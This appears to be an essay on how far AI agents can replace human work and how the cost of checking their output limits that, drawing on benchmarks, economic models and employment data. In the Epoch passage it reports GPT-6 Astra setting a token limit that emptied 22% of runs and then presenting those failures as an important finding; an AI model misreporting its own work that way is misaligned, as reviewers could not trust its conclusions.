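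The center also tried to replace its human reviewers with an AI judge that opened the files in real applications. It set the judge's threshold so that the judge accepted about as much of older models' work as people did. On newer models, the judge accepted far more than people did, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for people. People must therefore have rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 work that the judge accepted. One of GPT-5.5's projects was a bathroom design with an attractive picture made by an image generator. The actual 3D model was crude, but a judge could discover that only by opening it and inspecting the shapes. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it may still be useful for comparing agents.

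Agents in the July tests already had a form of automatic checking. A second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. The center found this improved the results but doesn't say by how much.

In an earlier analysis by Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 35.7% of failed projects were incomplete and 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt files. Software can often detect both kinds of failure. But 45.6% of failed projects were of poor quality, with flaws such as childish drawings, which is much harder for software to judge.

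The length of a job was a poor predictor of whether an agent could do it. In July, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time increased. The models failed at some jobs that take a professional little time, such as transcribing music, and finished some that take hours. The time horizon is therefore a poor measure of performance on the index. Even if agents could finish software tasks of any length, that would be little evidence that they could draw a floor plan.

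The index leaves out jobs that require talking with the client, physical work, or a long wait before anyone can judge the result, such as improving a website's position in search results. Many of those jobs are hard to check, so agents would probably find them harder to take over. The index also leaves out some programming work that reviewers could not easily inspect in a web browser, and agents might do better at that work.

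### Office work

Models quickly caught up with experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many professions. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts while the economic effects of AI remained muted.

One reason may be that the scores don't fully carry over to new tasks. Mercor, a company that sells data for training and testing models, wrote additional tasks and kept them private.

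| Model | Score on GDPval's original tasks | Score on Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

All five models did worse on Mercor's version. The new tasks may be harder, but Fable 5 also moved from last place to first, which suggests the public tasks had become a poor way to compare strong models. Newer models have continued to improve. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the company's internal successor to GDPval, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

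*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark. It concluded that their tasks are too self-contained for even a perfect score to show that AI could take over whole professions. In a real job, an employee often has to find out what the task is before starting on it.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria that apply to employees. But the work on every task would have needed revision or been unacceptable, so a person would have had to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding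 about the models under test, and a reviewer who read only the conclusions would probably have believed it.

Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. The task was probably easy to hand over because a person can check a simple chart against its data in about a minute. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard.

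Better models may not reduce the work of checking by much, because the remaining faults are harder to see. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a June 2026 test of 91 tasks from weeks-long projects, built from thousands of emails, messages and data files. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a person could find only by combining several sources. Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

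A model that met each of a task's 20 independent criteria 84% of the time would meet all 20 on only about 3% of tasks. On average, only about three criteria per task would need fixing, but the reviewer would have to check all 20 to find them.

Results look better where a program can check the outcome. The best model passed 45.9% of 122 professional tasks of this kind on Agents' Last Exam, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. These tasks differ too much from those in the other benchmarks to conclude that automatic checking explains the better results, and Zhang and colleagues found faults in many of this benchmark's verifiers.

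### Two economic models

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model based on the cost of automating a task and the cost of having people verify the result. More computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automation. The cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The model uses these two costs to divide work into four kinds.

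| | People can afford to check the result | People can't afford to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Reproducing ordinary invoices from the old invoicing program falls in the safe industrial zone, because comparing the outputs takes almost no effort. Long projects fall in the runaway risk zone if an expert would need months to find the agents' faults. Catalini and colleagues expect this second zone to grow.

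Suppose a firm has ten reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year, and each job takes six hours to check. They can check about 2,670 jobs a year, which is enough if agents produce 2,000 but only about 27% of the work if agents produce 10,000. In the second case, the firm can hire more reviewers, leave the agents idle some of the time, or release work that nobody has checked.

Catalini and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms towards releasing unchecked work, partly because other people bear some of the damage. In the earlier example, a fault that costs $20,000 makes the agent more expensive than the worker. But if customers bear $15,000 of that, the firm counts only the other $5,000, calculates the agent's cost as $1,350 and uses the agent anyway. If the firm had to pay for the whole loss, it would choose the worker.

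One argument against using AI to check AI is that the two share blind spots and so create false confidence. The AI judge on the Remote Labor Index fits this argument. But it seems too strong as a general rule, because proof checkers don't share a model's blind spots, and separate testers have caught faults that an agent's own tests missed.

The opposite view follows from one change to the cost condition. If software also does the checking, *H* approaches zero, *q* may fall below the worker's own error rate, and the firm compares $250 with $2,400. In an economic model where this happens for every task, wages for such work would fall towards the cost of the machine, because nobody would pay a person much more than that for the same job. People would keep only the jobs that laws or customers reserve for them. The Center for AI Safety's forecast for remote work is close to this.

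Catalini and colleagues themselves make part of the case for near-full substitution. They write that AI keeps turning unmeasured things into data, so more tasks can be automated, and that machines may one day handle unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. The two views therefore differ mainly on whether human checking will stay expensive. So far, this seems to depend on the task. Software can already do most of the checking when an agent copies an existing program, but the verifiers that agents write for less well-defined work are still much less accurate.

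Even if people keep checking the work, far fewer of them may be employed. In the first example, the review costs a quarter of the original wage, so at the same hourly pay, one person can review four tasks in the time one used to take. The firm would have to sell four times as many tasks to keep the same number of people busy. If it passed its whole saving on to customers, its price would fall by 44%. Some customers would buy four times as much software at that price, but few would buy four times as many tax returns.

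Automation can also change who does well within an occupation. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, modelled jobs exposed to AI, such as office administration. They found that workers who specialise in processing information leave these jobs and lose wages, while those who specialise in dealing with customers and coordinating others stay and earn more. An occupation's exposure to AI is therefore a poor guide to what happens to a particular worker.

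### Employment so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It used data from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees through June 2026, and found no widespread loss of jobs to AI. Employment in the sample had grown by about 6% since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

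Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, and most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

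Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. Some of their evidence points to AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, it remains when they exclude technology firms, and it is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data.

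The timing is also in dispute. Morgan Frank's team at the University of Pittsburgh analysed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and US unemployment data, and found that conditions in exposed occupations began to worsen in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. IT之家's *澳大利亚央行研究：AI 最先冲击年轻劳动者* describes this work and a Danish study of 25,000 workers, which found no measurable change in pay or hours although 64% of them used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some trends started early, but reply that by November 2022 exposed jobs had only returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later decline took them below it. This is a reasonable answer to the idea that firms were just undoing a hiring boom, but it doesn't rule out other causes after 2022.

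In software, job postings have risen alongside the use of AI agents. GitHub, which hosts software projects, says that AI agents took part in one in three proposed code changes in October 2026, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier. The job site Indeed's index of US software postings rose from 61.1 in May 2025 to 78.1 in October 2026, still well below its 2022 peak of 233.8. Expansión's *Hay más empleos para programadores, pero la IA complica el camino* (2026) reports that postings for experienced developers accounted for 71% of the rise in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was about 20% lower than in 2024.

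The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of software developers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, and the number of computer programmers to fall by 7%. The bureau classes people who write code to a specification as programmers and people who design systems as developers. The difference would be consistent with a future in which agents write code and people decide what to build, but a forecast isn't evidence that this will happen.

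Announced layoffs are weaker evidence than payroll data. US employers cited AI in 121,401 planned job cuts through October 2026, according to International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026). That is more than double the 2025 total, but the monthly number fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. Agents became much more capable over those months, so capability alone can't explain the numbers. Employers may also find it easier to blame job cuts on AI than on poor sales.

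Freelance platforms should show effects sooner, because a client can stop ordering work without dismissing anybody. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from 2021 to early 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Education, job history and client ratings also became less predictive of who got hired, while price became more predictive. Ratings can help clients choose freelancers whose work they can't judge. Clients may now rely on ratings less because AI has made freelancers' work more alike, or because they can use AI to check the work, but the hiring data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

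Demand seems to have fallen most for the smallest contracts. Huxiu's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026) reports that Upwork's managers told investors that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less, which would include the median project in the Remote Labor Index. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, while the whole market fell by 19.1%, so entry-level work fell by about 13% relative to the market. The general decline may have causes besides AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours on projects related to AI, so some demand has moved rather than disappeared.

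### The missing study of verification

None of these studies isolates the role of verification. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating the "checkable, process-intensive tasks" that used to justify hiring beginners, but they don't measure how checkable each task is. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) lists human verification steps as one of several reasons people use AI for fewer tasks than it could speed up, but doesn't estimate how much each reason matters.

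*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) comes closest to ranking occupations by how easily a machine could check the work. It rates every US occupation's exposure to automation by reinforcement learning, which requires some way to score attempts. Executives have the lowest exposure of any level of seniority, perhaps because nobody can score a strategy quickly. But across all occupations, the ratings have a 0.91 correlation with an older measure of exposure to language models. If employment falls in jobs that rank high on both, researchers can't easily tell which kind of exposure was responsible. The ratings also haven't yet been compared with actual automation.

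A better study would record how many hours firms spend checking AI's work in each occupation, then compare hiring in pairs of occupations that AI can do equally well but that differ in checking time. If the need for checking limits how far AI replaces workers, employment should fall more where checking takes less time. Comparing workers by age alone can't show whether this is so, because beginners may do both the tasks that are easiest to check and the tasks that AI learned best from books and manuals.

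### What people would still do

Most occupations mix work that is cheap to check with work that isn't. The examples below are plausible cases rather than measurements.

| Occupation | Cheap to check | Slow or expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Whether a new program gives the same output as the old one | Whether other people can still change the code in three years |
| Bookkeeper | Whether the accounts balance | Whether a doubtful debt will be paid |
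| Translator | Whether the names and numbers match | Whether the tone is right, if the client can't read the language |
| Architect | Whether the measurements agree across drawings | Whether people will like living in the house |
| Lawyer | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether the argument will persuade a judge |
| Manager | Whether the budget adds up | Whether the firm entered the right market |

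An easy check isn't always enough. Accounts can balance even when a payment is recorded in the wrong place, and a cited case can be real without supporting the lawyer's point. An agent would probably take over the tasks in the middle column first, and the person would spend more time on those in the last column.

Somebody also has to set the aims. On the invoicing job, the bookkeeper has to decide how invoices in the second currency should work, which no test can settle. That decision might take only an afternoon, so people can remain necessary and still have less paid work than before.

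A task can still need a person to take responsibility for the result even when the agent is accurate. Anthropic's report mentions authorising drug refills, which an earlier study rated as a task that a language model could make at least twice as fast. A wrong refill can injure a patient, and a pharmacy needs someone with the authority to approve refills. Catalini and colleagues expect more of the money in such work to go to whoever guarantees the result and pays if it is wrong. Guaranteeing results might employ fewer people than doing the work did, since one insurer can cover thousands of jobs.

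Judging results takes experience that people have mostly gained by doing the work. Catalini and colleagues warn that automating beginners' tasks reduces the later supply of experts who can check agents. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) adds that having fewer evaluators would raise the cost of each check, even in fields where checking works well now. Catalini and colleagues also suggest that simulated practice might replace some of the lost experience. A trainee bookkeeper could look for planted errors in a thousand invoices in a week, though this would teach little about dealing with customers who dispute a bill.

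Firms have to decide now whether to train beginners as reviewers. A beginner hired in 2026 might need ten years to become a good reviewer, and by then agents may check their own work well enough that the firm no longer needs one. If agents still can't, firms that stopped hiring beginners will have to compete for the few experienced reviewers that other firms trained.
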